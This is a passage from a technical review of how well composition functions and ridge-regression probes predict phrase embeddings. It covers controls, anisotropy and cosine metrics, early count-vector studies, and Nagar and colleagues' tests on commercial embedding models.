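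A control, such as a probe fitted to shuffled data, also needs a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reuses the real probe's penalty for its control probes, which gives both the same capacity to overfit. For ridge regression, this can exaggerate the difference in their performance. A penalty tuned on shuffled phrases would usually be very large, so the control would always predict roughly the mean phrase embedding and explain almost none of the variance. With the real probe's weaker penalty, the control fits noise and does worse on new phrases than predicting the mean would. It is safer to report the control's results with both penalties.

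### Why new pairs are an easy test

One test is to leave "red ball" out of the fitting data, keep other phrases that contain each word, and measure how well the probe predicts the missing embedding. This test can mislead on a small grid of adjectives and nouns, because a matrix can map linearly independent word embeddings to any set of vectors.

Let the rows of U be the 25 adjective embeddings and the rows of T any 25 target vectors. Because the embeddings are linearly independent, UUᵀ has an inverse, and the matrix

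M = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹T

satisfies UM = UUᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹T = T, so it sends every adjective exactly to its target. Twenty-five vectors of 768 numbers are almost certain to be linearly independent, and the argument can hold for up to 768 adjectives, or 3,072 with OpenAI's larger embeddings.

Without a penalty, the probe is therefore the free additive model. To predict the vector for "red ball", it estimates a vector for "red" from "red cup", "red chair" and other phrases with "red", estimates a vector for "ball" from other phrases with "ball", and adds the two. Replacing every word's embedding with 768 random numbers would not change the predictions for held-out pairs, as long as the remaining phrases still linked all the words together.

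The ridge penalty discourages large weights, so the probe tends to map words with similar embeddings, probably including "red" and "maroon", to similar places. This helps when each word appears in only a few of the phrases used for fitting, because data about one word can then improve predictions for similar words. When each word has around 20 partners, this adds little, and random vectors should do about as well as real embeddings.

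A good score on held-out pairs still shows that the phrase embeddings are nearly additive, meaning that the interaction between adjective and noun is small. But it leaves open whether the embedding of "red" on its own is related to what "red" contributes to "red ball", which a composition function should establish.

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses the free additive model. One of its datasets has 2,458 sentences, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as a film's genre or the name of a cinema. The sentences contain 90 different combinations of concepts, and Guo and colleagues average the embeddings for each combination. They then leave out one combination, find the 47 concept vectors whose sums best fit the other averages, and predict the missing average by adding the relevant vectors.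 The inputs are lists of zeros and ones, so the result is clearly not evidence about the embeddings of the concept words.

### Testing on new words

Leaving out a word altogether removes the shortcut. Suppose "crimson" appears in none of the fitting phrases, and let u* be its embedding. With the penalty included, the matrix for the adjectives becomes M = Uᵀ(UUᵀ + kI)⁻¹T, and the predicted contribution of "crimson" is a weighted sum of the contributions of the known adjectives. The weights are

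g = (UUᵀ + kI)⁻¹Uu*

The vector Uu* lists the dot products of the embedding of "crimson" with those of the known adjectives. If "crimson" has an embedding similar to that of "red", the probe predicts that it contributes to "crimson ball" roughly what "red" contributes to "red ball". The geometry of the word embeddings now matters, because the prediction succeeds only if adjectives with similar embeddings make similar contributions to phrases.

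Random vectors fail this test. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, so "crimson" gets almost no weight on any known adjective and the probe predicts an average adjective. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same property undermined another finding. Researchers had reported that unrelated concepts have vectors at right angles, but others observed that the vectors of random concepts are nearly at right angles too.

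On a 25-by-25 grid, the possible splits look like this:

| Left out of fitting | Fitting phrases | Test phrases | What can carry the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the pairs | 500 | 125 | a separate vector for every word |
| 5 adjectives | 500 | 125 | a vector for each noun, and resemblance to known adjectives |
| 5 adjectives and 5 nouns | 400 | 25 with two new words | resemblance to known words only |

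If the final test uses new words, the cross-validation that sets the penalty should also hold out whole words. Otherwise the penalty will be suited to new pairs of familiar words.

With five adjectives left out, the probe also has only 20 examples of how an adjective's embedding relates to its contribution, even though it is fitted on 500 phrases. A poor score may then mean only that 20 adjectives are too few, so it helps to repeat the test with larger vocabularies and see whether the score is still rising.

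Word splits can also be too easy. Nagar and colleagues' 25 adjectives are 12 colours, 7 materials and 6 words for size or shape. They include both "big" and "large", so a probe fitted without "big" can treat it as "large". Leaving out all the colours at once would be a much harder test. Results can depend heavily on which words a test contains. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, reached 75 per cent on one test of analogies but less than 30 per cent on a larger one. They argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

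### How anisotropy inflates cosine

Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's embeddings to point in similar directions, can make a poor prediction look good. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and every two of them have cosine 0.85. Add the embeddings of two words and compare the sum with a phrase that contains neither. The dot product is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7. The squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.85 = 3.7, so the cosine is

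1.7 / √3.7 ≈ 0.88

The sum is closer to the unrelated phrase than either word is, because adding vectors reinforces what they share and partly cancels the rest. Predicting the average of a large number of such embeddings every time does better still, with a cosine of √0.85, or about 0.92, even though it ignores the words altogether. Ridge regression has a constant term that can supply this average, and vector addition does not, so ridge regression could achieve a higher cosine without capturing anything more about individual words.

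The average cosine between random texts differs greatly between models. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found averages for random Reddit comments of 0.111 in mpnet and 0.520 in BGE, two models trained to compare sentences, and 0.924 in DeBERTa, a transformer without such training. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found an average of 0.996 for random sentences in GPT-2, an early text generator. The table applies the calculation to these figures and to the example above. Its last column gives the variance explained by predictions whose cosine with the true phrase embeddings is always 0.95. Short phrases may have different averages from comments and sentences, so the rows are only illustrations.

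| Model | Cosine of random pairs | Sum of two unrelated words | Average embedding | Variance explained at cosine 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.149 | 0.333 | 89% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.596 | 0.721 | 80% |
| Example | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.922 | 35% |
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.961 | below zero |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | below zero |

A cosine of 0.95 is thus a good result for mpnet and worse than guessing the average for DeBERTa.

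Nagar and colleagues allow for anisotropy by comparing their predictions' cosines with those of 1,000 random pairs of compounds. This baseline is somewhat too low because each random pair consists of two real embeddings, and the sum of two unrelated words already scores higher (0.88 instead of 0.85 in the example). They measure the gap between the two sets of cosines with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum once two distributions stop overlapping, however far apart they are. Nearly all their values for compounds in the commercial models are just under 0.833, the maximum for one common version of the measure, so the differences between these values probably mean little.

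Liu and Neubig divide the average distance between a prediction and the embedding of the right phrase by the average distance between a prediction and the embedding of a random phrase, where distance is 1 minus cosine. If the average cosines are 0.97 and 0.94, the distances are 0.03 and 0.06 and the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that predictions are, on average, no closer to their own phrases than to random ones.

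### Better measures of fit

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average phrase embedding before comparing embeddings. Unrelated phrases then have cosines near zero on average. But a phrase close to the average, as "big box" might be, has a short vector after centring, so even a small error can change its direction a lot, and cosine measures only direction.

Liu and Shu found that centring vectors and rescaling them to length 1 can reverse a result. They reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI model. The stories written with an AI model's idea were more alike than the others, but after centring and rescaling they appeared less alike in all three embedding models Liu and Shu tried. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, and rescaling magnified what remained of their vectors after centring. When Liu and Shu measured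 squared distances from each group's average, without rescaling, the original result returned.

Variance explained is also based on squared distances:

R² = 1 − Σ‖w − ŵ‖² / Σ‖w − w̄‖²

Here w is a phrase's real embedding, ŵ is the prediction and w̄ is the average embedding of the fitting phrases. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. In the table's simplified case, all embeddings have length 1 and all pairs have cosine c. If each prediction has cosine q with the real embedding and the length that minimizes its squared error, then R² = (q² − c)/(1 − c).

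A single R² can hide poor predictions on most coordinates. According to Parupudi, one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates accounts for 41 per cent of the variance. A probe that predicted this coordinate perfectly but explained none of the variance in the others would have an R² of 0.41. Reporting R² separately for the directions with the most variance and for the remainder would reveal the problem.

Some researchers delete the largest directions instead, but this can remove meaning. Parupudi measured how well cosine similarity correlated with reference judgements of sentence similarity. Deleting the ten largest directions raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42 in nine models with concentrated variance, but lowered it by 0.014 in ten models with evenly spread variance. A model's training does not reliably predict whether its variance is concentrated. E5-Mistral has concentrated variance despite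 being trained with a cosine objective, while multilingual BERT has evenly spread variance without such training.

Another check ranks candidate phrases by how similar their embeddings are to the prediction. Guo and colleagues count how often the correct embedding is among the five nearest, and also report cosine similarity and squared error. With 90 candidates, random guessing would succeed about once in 18 attempts.

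A probe's ranking score depends heavily on which other phrases are candidates. A probe that uses only the noun predicts the same vector for all 25 phrases ending in "ball". If those 25 phrases are the nearest to that vector, the right one will be in the top five 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for guessing among all 625 phrases. Ranking "red ball" against only the other "ball" phrases tests whether the probe captures the adjective, and ranking it against only the other "red" phrases tests whether it captures the noun. Even a perfect ranking is weak evidence about the size of the errors, because a prediction can be nearest to the right phrase and still miss most of the interaction between adjective and noun.

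Text length can also affect cosine similarity. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths, DeBERTa's average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Two-word phrases vary much less in length, but a tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens, so it makes sense to choose rivals with similar token counts.

### Control tasks

A probe may succeed because the vectors carry the information it is meant to detect, or because it has memorised the answers for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained classifiers to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A classifier can learn this task only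 by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Its selectivity was only 4.5 because it was much better at memorising but hardly better at the real task. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights as ridge regression does, also raised selectivity at some settings.

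The natural equivalent for phrases is to give each adjective and each noun a random output vector and make the target for each phrase the sum of its two outputs. By the argument about free vectors, an unpenalised linear map would predict these targets perfectly on held-out pairs from a 25-by-25 grid, so its selectivity could not be above zero, however well it predicted the real phrases. Using a linear probe therefore does not guard against memorising words, but leaving out whole words does, because a new word's embedding contains no information about its random output. Hewitt and Liang point out the same limit in their own task, where a probe can only guess at words absent from its training data.

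Later work questioned what control tasks measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the vectors may contain the random labels. A vector that identifies its word also determines any label that depends only on that word. The free-vector argument relies on the same fact.

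In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. More bits are needed when the probe requires many examples or a complicated rule. Liu and Neubig adapted this idea to phrase vectors. They fitted their probes on between 0.005 and 100 per cent of the training data and compared the areas under the resulting curves. For ridge regression, such a curve is most useful when its horizontal axis is the number of different words.

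Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends reporting them, using the simplest adequate probe, and checking that results hold across data splits.

### Controls for a composition probe

Each of the controls below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the procedure alone.

| Control | What changes | What an equally good score would suggest |
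|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | phrase embeddings go to the wrong word pairs | the score reflects what all phrases share |
| Random word vectors | each word gets an arbitrary vector | the probe only needs to tell words apart |
| Untrained encoder | the network keeps its design but has random weights | the effect comes from the design or the tokens, not from training |
| Noun only or adjective only | the probe receives one word | the other word adds little |
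| Reversed word order | the model encodes "ball red" | the prediction reflects which words occur, not their grammatical roles |
| Non-linear comparator | the probe can combine the words in other ways | the linear rule misses little that this comparator can find |

Guo and colleagues repeat their shuffling 100 times to find the range of scores expected by chance. If none of the 100 shuffles matches the real score, the usual estimate of the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. A full shuffle is a weak test, however, because a probe that used only the noun would easily pass it.

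A partial shuffle is a stricter test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether inserting an internal vector from one run of a language model into another will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. The equivalent for phrases is to shuffle the embeddings only among phrases with the same noun. This preserves everything the noun contributes, so any advantage over the shuffle must come from the adjective.

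On a complete grid, the variance of the phrase embeddings divides exactly into shares due to nouns, adjectives and their interaction, and a one-word baseline can explain at most the share due to its word. If the shares were 80, 15 and 5 per cent, a noun-only model could explain 80 per cent of the variance, and no additive model could explain more than 95 per cent. A ridge score of 85 per cent on new adjectives would then mean that the probe had captured only a third of what adjectives contribute, or 5 of their 15 percentage points.

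An untrained encoder can be a strong baseline. With mean pooling, residual connections carry each token's initial vector into the final embedding, so a network with random weights may produce nearly additive embeddings. A high cosine alone would not show that the embeddings are nearly additive, since Guo and colleagues' untrained BERT scored 0.988 with both real and shuffled pairings.

Reversing the word order tests whether the probe's success depends on grammar. If a probe fitted on "red ball" predicts the embedding of "ball red" just as well, its success does not depend on "red" modifying "ball". Researchers cannot run this test on the phrases in most grids, because each word appears in only one role. In Nagar and colleagues' lists, "glass" is the only word that is both an adjective and a noun.

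The non-linear comparator needs as much care as the ridge regression. Nagar and colleagues trained their network to maximise cosine, while ridge regression minimises squared error, so the two models differ in training objective as well as form. Liu and Neubig's network is also limited in form. Judging by the dimensions they give, it combines the two parts one coordinate at a time, so no number in the output can depend on two different coordinates of the input. They say that it is not the best possible network.

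A comparator can also do worse than a linear probe just because it overfits. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer, on small networks trained to track things such as nested brackets. Adding the hidden layer raised the score slightly in some networks (from 0.961 to 0.969) and lowered it in others (from 0.560 to 0.525).

Embedding models normally return the same vector each time they process a text, so the interaction on a complete grid contains no measurement noise. A fair comparison model could start from the best additive fit and try to predict the remaining interaction for held-out pairs, for example with a bilinear map restricted to a few dimensions. If it succeeds, the interaction follows a pattern that the linear rule cannot express. If it fails, the interaction may be specific to each phrase, or the model may have had too few phrases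 to find the pattern.

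## Regression studies on word-count vectors, 2008 to 2017

Researchers first used regression to predict phrase vectors around 2010, using word vectors built by counting. To make a vector for "ball", they counted how often each of several thousand context words, such as "kick" or "dance", occurred near "ball" in a large collection of texts (a corpus). Each context word's count became one entry in the vector. They then reweighted the counts to emphasize informative context words, and often compressed the vector to a few hundred numbers.

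A phrase can be given a vector in the same way as a word, by counting the words that occur near it. These studies call the vector counted for a phrase such as "red ball" its observed vector. The earliest comparisons of composition functions relied on human ratings instead of observed vectors.

### Human ratings as the first test

In 2008, Mitchell and Lapata tested composition on subjects and verbs. The meaning of "glowed" depends on its subject, so a good composition function should place "fire glowed" nearer to "burned" than to "beamed" and do the opposite for "face glowed". They asked 49 volunteers to rate the similarity of 120 pairs of such sentences from 1 to 7.

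Addition failed this test. Its average cosine was 0.59 both for pairs chosen to be similar and for pairs chosen to be dissimilar, whereas the elementwise product averaged 0.42 for the similar pairs and 0.28 for the dissimilar ones. The rank correlation with individual ratings was 0.04 for addition, 0.08 for the verb's vector alone and 0.17 for the product. The volunteers' agreement with one another was only 0.40.

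A made-up example in the same paper shows why multiplication might help. In it, "horse" occurs 0, 6, 2, 10 and 4 times near "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey", and "run" occurs 1, 8, 4, 4 and 0 times near the same words. The sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and the product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). "Stable" and "gallop" make up 72 per cent of the sum's total and 92 per cent of the product's. But the product also discards "jockey", which is relevant to a running horse, because its count with "run" is zero.

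*Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) extended the ratings to adjective-noun phrases, noun-noun compounds and verbs with objects. *Composing distributions* (Ganesalingam and Herbelot) counts eight composition functions in that comparison and gives "new information" and "further evidence" as an example pair of phrases. For adjective-noun phrases, the product's best correlation with the ratings was 0.46, slightly ahead of weighted addition and dilation, both at 0.44, according to *Spicy Adjectives and Nominal Donkeys* (Vecchi, Marelli and colleagues, 2016). When Vecchi and colleagues repeated the test with their own vectors, weighted addition came first with 0.45 and the product scored 0.40.

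### The phrase's own vector as a target

Guevara (2010), in *A Regression Model of Adjective-Noun Compositionality in Distributional Semantics*, fitted a composition function to observed phrase vectors. Guevara rewrote the British National Corpus so that frequent adjective-noun pairs became single tokens, such as "nice_house", then built vectors for these pairs just as for single words. The study used the 1,380 pairs that occurred more than 400 times. For each vector, Guevara counted how often 3,000 context words appeared within five words on either side, then compressed the counts to 500 numbers.

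Guevara used partial least squares to fit the function, a shared linear map, on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 380. Like ridge regression, this method works with many inputs and few examples, but it does so by replacing the inputs with a smaller number of weighted sums that help predict the outputs. Guevara set the parameters by cross-validation.

For each test phrase, Guevara listed the ten vectors nearest to the observed one, from a pool of all the observed test vectors and every function's predictions. The list included the regression's prediction for the phrase in 219 of 380 cases, the product's in four, and the sum's in none.

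Part of the regression's advantage probably came from measuring straight-line distance instead of cosine. The product's distances all lay between 0.973 and 1.019, as one would expect if the observed vectors had length 1 and the products were almost zero. The sum's distance averaged 1.485. If the observed vectors did have length 1, shortening each sum appropriately would have reduced its distance to 1 or less without changing its direction. The regression, which could learn the right length from the data, averaged 0.866.

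A second test compared the neighbours of each prediction with those of the observed phrase. Addition did best, scoring 625 of a possible 7,600 points, against 263 for the regression and 37 for the product. Guevara warned that some of the pairs might be fixed expressions, which a study of composition ought to exclude.

### One matrix per adjective

In *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) objected to using the same map for every adjective. "Red" describes the outside of a Ferrari but the inside of a watermelon, and "green" means different things in "green chair" and "green initiative". They hoped a matrix for "green" could map the concrete features of nouns to features related to colour, and the abstract ones to features related to politics.

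Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) chose 36 common adjectives, including "red", "new" and "possible", and 1,420 nouns. Of the possible combinations, 26,440 occurred in a sample of their corpus. They built word-count vectors from the full corpus of 2.83 billion words and compressed each vector to 300 numbers. For each phrase, they fitted the adjective's matrix by partial least squares, using the other phrases with that adjective. Each adjective had from about 200 to more than 1,000 such phrases.

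Leaving out a noun when each adjective has its own matrix is a harder test than leaving out a pair under a shared linear map. The matrix for "red" is fitted without "ball", so the prediction for "red ball" must come from how "ball" resembles other nouns, not from a separate vector stored for each noun. However, the method makes no prediction for an adjective without observed phrases.

Baroni and Zamparelli ranked 40,999 words and phrases by their cosine with each predicted vector and recorded the position of the true phrase. The median position was 170 for the adjective matrices, 257 for addition, 448 for the noun's vector alone, and 1,000 or worse for multiplication and for Guevara's shared map. Even with the adjective matrices, the true phrase fell outside the first 1,000 in 27 per cent of cases.

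The adjective matrices were most accurate where they had the most data. "New", the most successful adjective, had a median rank of 34. Predictions were worse for rare phrases, and from their own reading of a few examples, Baroni and Zamparelli suspected that inaccurate observed vectors were sometimes the cause. For example, the observed vector for "historical thing" was closest to "different today", while the predicted vector was closest to "historical reality".

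Baroni and Zamparelli attributed the shared map's failure to a lack of flexibility, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because addition did far better and is a special case of the shared map, apart from the rescaling of word vectors to length 1. The map was probably badly estimated. They fitted it on samples of 2,000 phrases that contained only their 36 adjectives, and they noted that Guevara's data was much more varied.

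### Ordinary and intensional adjectives

Later results support this explanation. In *Intensionality was only alleged*, Boleda, Baroni and colleagues fitted the shared map on the 10,000 most frequent phrases in their data, leaving out test phrases. Its predictions had an average cosine of 0.52 with the observed vectors, compared with 0.48 for weighted addition. The adjective matrices again did best, with 0.60.

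They mainly asked whether intensional adjectives such as "alleged" and "former" are harder to predict than adjectives such as "white" and "ripe". An earlier study by Boleda and other colleagues had compared intensional adjectives only with colours and had not separated fitting data from test data. This time they matched 16 intensional adjectives with 16 others of similar frequency and tested 50 held-out phrases for each adjective.

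Boleda and colleagues found no difference between intensional adjectives and the rest. The adjective matrices averaged 0.60 for both groups, weighted addition averaged 0.48 for both, and the shared map averaged 0.52 for intensional adjectives and 0.51 for the rest. They concluded that even "white" and "ripe" do more than add features to a noun, because the two functions with fitted matrices did best in both groups.

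The result does not show that the vectors captured the difference between a murderer and an alleged murderer, because news reports about either are likely to mention police, courts and victims. An adjective can therefore have a regular effect on the words around a phrase even when the phrase does not imply that the noun applies.

The table lists the scores for adjective-noun phrases. The first two columns give correlations with the 2010 similarity ratings, the first using Mitchell and Lapata's vectors and the second using those of Vecchi and colleagues. The third gives Baroni and Zamparelli's median ranks, where lower is better, and the last gives the average cosines from Boleda and colleagues.

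| Function | Ratings, original vectors | Ratings, repeated test | Median rank of true phrase | Cosine with observed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 0.37 | 0.44 | 257 | – |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | 0.48 |
| Elementwise product | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1,000 or worse | 0.32 |
| Dilation | 0.44 | 0.41 | – | 0.42 |
| Shared linear map | – | – | 1,000 or worse | 0.52 |
| Adjective matrix | – | 0.37 | 170 | 0.60 |
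| Noun alone | – | – | 448 | 0.40 |

The adjective matrices predicted observed vectors best but did worst in the repeated rating test. When Vecchi and colleagues compared the observed vectors directly, they found a correlation with the ratings of only 0.42, slightly below the 0.45 for weighted addition. Boleda and colleagues cite evidence in favour of observed vectors, including an experiment in which people consistently preferred the nearest neighbours of observed phrase vectors to challenging alternatives. Even so, a function that predicts observed vectors more accurately need not agree better with people.

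### Why multiplication depends on the coordinates

Negative numbers are only one of two causes of the product's poor results. Baroni and Zamparelli compressed their vectors by singular value decomposition, which produces negative entries. The product did better on the original 10,000-dimensional vectors than on the compressed ones, so they reported its results on the originals. Setting entries to zero where the two words' compressed vectors had opposite signs improved the results, but they remained worse than those on the original vectors.

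Multiplying two count vectors keeps the contexts that both words share. In a compressed vector or a transformer embedding, the sign of a coordinate has no fixed meaning. Reversing every sign in every vector would leave all the cosines between texts unchanged, so the model would be just as good for search. But the product of two word vectors would stay the same while the phrase's vector reversed, so a cosine of 0.6 between them would become −0.6. A score that depends on such an arbitrary choice is weak evidence about composition. This is consistent with the results of Nagar and colleagues, who later tried multiplication on transformer embeddings and found average cosines between −0.610 and 0.001.

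Multiplication can fail even when the vectors are non-negative. Boleda and colleagues compressed their counts with a method that produces no negative entries, and the product still scored below the noun alone. They judged multiplication too severe because it removes every dimension the two words do not share and inflates the ones they do. This is a handicap when reproducing a phrase's actual vector, though it may be tolerable when judging which phrases are alike.

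### Predicting which phrases people reject

A phrase that never occurs in a corpus has no observed vector. Vecchi and colleagues studied about 26,000 such phrases, which combined common adjectives and nouns but were absent from a corpus of 2.8 billion words. Some, such as "grooved tangerine", are easy to understand, while others, such as "residential steak", make little sense. In an online experiment, 898 people saw about 115,000 pairs of these phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that made more sense.

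Vecchi and colleagues used ridge regression to fit 663 adjective matrices, each on between 100 and just over 1,000 phrases that occurred in the corpus. They chose the penalties by a form of cross-validation. Nagar and colleagues' probe also uses ridge regression, but it fits one map for all adjectives, as Guevara did.

The researchers expected a nonsensical adjective to move the phrase's vector far from the noun's. A marble iPad has at least the shape of an iPad, but it is hard to say which properties of an onion a legislative onion would have. They therefore predicted that, of two phrases, people would prefer the one whose composed vector had the higher cosine with its noun.

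| Basis for choosing a phrase | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Always the second phrase | 51.5% |
| Cosine with noun, elementwise product | 55.4% |
| Cosine with noun, weighted addition | 56.6% |
| Cosine with noun, dilation | 56.7% |
| Cosine with noun, adjective matrix | 57.0% |
| Fit between adjective and noun, without composition | 56.4% |

The gains over always choosing the second phrase are real but small. With so many pairs, even a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. The cosine with the noun still improved predictions in a statistical model that also included word length, the number of phrases each word occurs in, and an estimate of how likely the two words were to occur together.

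Two of these scores do not really depend on composition. Vecchi and colleagues scaled all word vectors to length 1 before combining them. If c is the cosine between the adjective and the noun, weighted addition with their weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives a phrase vector whose cosine with the noun is

(0.7 + 0.3c) / √(0.58 + 0.42c)

For dilation, with their settings, it is

20c / √(1 + 399c²)

The second expression always rises with c, and the first does when c is above about −0.43. Both methods therefore pick the phrase whose adjective and noun are more alike, and one could find that phrase by comparing words such as "residential" and "steak" directly. This explains why their scores are almost the same. The adjective matrices use information from other phrases, but they score only 0.3 percentage points higher than dilation.

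The two methods differ more in the neighbours of their composed vectors. For "continuous uprising", weighted addition gave a vector close to "uprising" and "armed resistance", while the adjective matrix gave one close to "constant warfare" and "continuous war". Vecchi and colleagues preferred the matrices for this reason, although they compared only a few examples.

### Contexts of use and computed phrase vectors

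An observed vector summarises the contexts in which people used a phrase. When a regression accurately predicts the vector for "red ball" from the vectors for "red" and "ball", the phrase's contexts follow regularly from those of its words, which is a finding about English usage. In Guevara's corpus, the vectors for a phrase and its words even came from separate occurrences, because an occurrence of "nice_house" no longer counted as an occurrence of "house".

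A transformer computes its vector for "red ball" from the same tokens and weights it uses for "red" and "ball" alone, so some relation between the three vectors is built in, even before training. How a phrase is used in text affects its vector only through the weights, for example if training on many texts about the Red Cross has taught the network to treat those two words as a name.

The word-count vector of a rare phrase is estimated from the few sentences in which the phrase occurred, so a composition function can fail to predict it because the vector itself is unreliable. A transformer's vector for a phrase, even one as unusual as "residential steak", does not have this sampling error.

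## Vector addition and ridge regression on commercial embedding models

In 2025, Nagar and colleagues applied the older composition functions to transformer embeddings from BERT and from commercial models by Google, Mistral and OpenAI. They compared vector addition, weighted addition, the elementwise product, dilation, ridge regression and a small neural network. They concluded that ridge regression predicts the embeddings best, that vector addition does almost as well, and that the commercial models are much more compositional than BERT. They attributed this compositionality to the models' architecture, not their training.

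Most of their scores are for compounds such as "bookstore". For adjective-noun phrases they scored only vector addition.

### The compounds and phrases

The compounds come from LADEC, a database for psychology experiments. Gagné, Spalding and Schmidtke (2019) built it by joining 76,424 short words in every possible pair and keeping the results that appear as nouns in existing word lists. Research assistants then separated real compounds such as "necklace" from accidental ones such as "carpet", whose meaning is unrelated to "car" or "pet". This left 8,376 compounds, all written as one word.

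The database has 8,956 entries but fewer compounds, because some compounds can be split in more than one way. "Bluestone" has entries for blue + stone, blues + tone and bluest + one. Nagar and colleagues describe their data as 8,956 compounds, which suggests that they kept the wrong splits. They also report average human ratings, after rescaling, of 0.644 for how much meaning the first word keeps in the compound and 0.693 for the second. Rescaling the averages of Gagné and colleagues to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly these numbers with the wrong splits included, but 0.640 and 0.703 without them. So about 6 per cent of the predictions probably started from the wrong words. This can have only a small effect on average cosines, but it matters for the comparison with human ratings.

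Nagar and colleagues also invented compounds by pairing LADEC's first words with its second words at random. They removed any that already existed and kept 10,000, including "zoodough" and "hemnut". They had no human ratings for these, but expected readers to find them fairly transparent, for example by reading "zoodough" as dough used in a zoo. Their third dataset is the grid of 25 adjectives and 25 nouns.

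The commercial models return one embedding per text. For BERT, Nagar and colleagues used the last layer's vector at the special opening token. They did not train BERT further to make this vector a good embedding of the whole text.

They compared the cosines between predicted and real embeddings with a baseline, the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of LADEC compounds such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0 would mean the two sets have the same distribution.

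### Scores for compounds

Each cell of the table shows the average cosine followed by the divergence from the baseline. Nagar and colleagues give no divergence for the product.

| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second word alone | 0.751 / 0.723 | 0.762 / 0.752 | 0.485 / 0.729 | 0.875 / 0.209 |
| Vector addition | 0.852 / 0.824 | 0.854 / 0.829 | 0.609 / 0.819 | 0.891 / 0.289 |
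| Weighted addition | 0.854 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.829 | 0.609 / 0.819 | 0.891 / 0.294 |
| Dilation | 0.854 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.829 | 0.607 / 0.818 | 0.891 / 0.293 |
| Elementwise product | −0.038 / – | −0.042 / – | 0.001 / – | −0.610 / – |
| Small neural network | 0.865 / 0.827 | 0.854 / 0.829 | 0.673 / 0.825 | 0.932 / 0.496 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 / 0.829 | 0.914 / 0.831 | 0.767 / 0.830 | 0.932 / 0.501 |

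The first row comes from an appendix, where it has a different name. Before settling on gradient descent, Nagar and colleagues tested values of λ between −1 and 1 for dilation, and λ = 1 worked best for every model. With that value, the dilation formula reduces to (u · u)v, which points in the same direction as v. These results are therefore a baseline that ignores the first word.

Gradient descent gave larger values of λ, and dilation then scored almost exactly the same as addition. If all embeddings have length 1 and the two words have cosine c, dilation produces v + (λ − 1)cu. For Google's model λ was 3.11, so a pair of words with a cosine of about 0.47 gets exactly u + v, and other pairs get something close to it. The best weights for weighted addition on Google's model were 4.07 for the first word and 2.99 for the second, which raised the average cosine by only 0.002 over plain addition.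 All three functions produce vectors with nearly the same direction, so their similar scores are really one result.

### A divergence near its maximum

For the three commercial models, the divergences in the table's addition row and every row below it lie between 0.818 and 0.831. On the invented compounds, for which the published scores cover Mistral's model, the highest value is 0.832. Nagar and colleagues take the small differences between these numbers as part of the evidence that addition is nearly as good as ridge regression, but the differences may be small because the measure is close to its maximum.

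The divergence compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a value's probabilities under two distributions. If P and Q do not overlap, each nonzero probability in P or Q is twice the corresponding probability in M. D is then log 2 in both terms, so the maximum is log 2, however far apart the distributions are.

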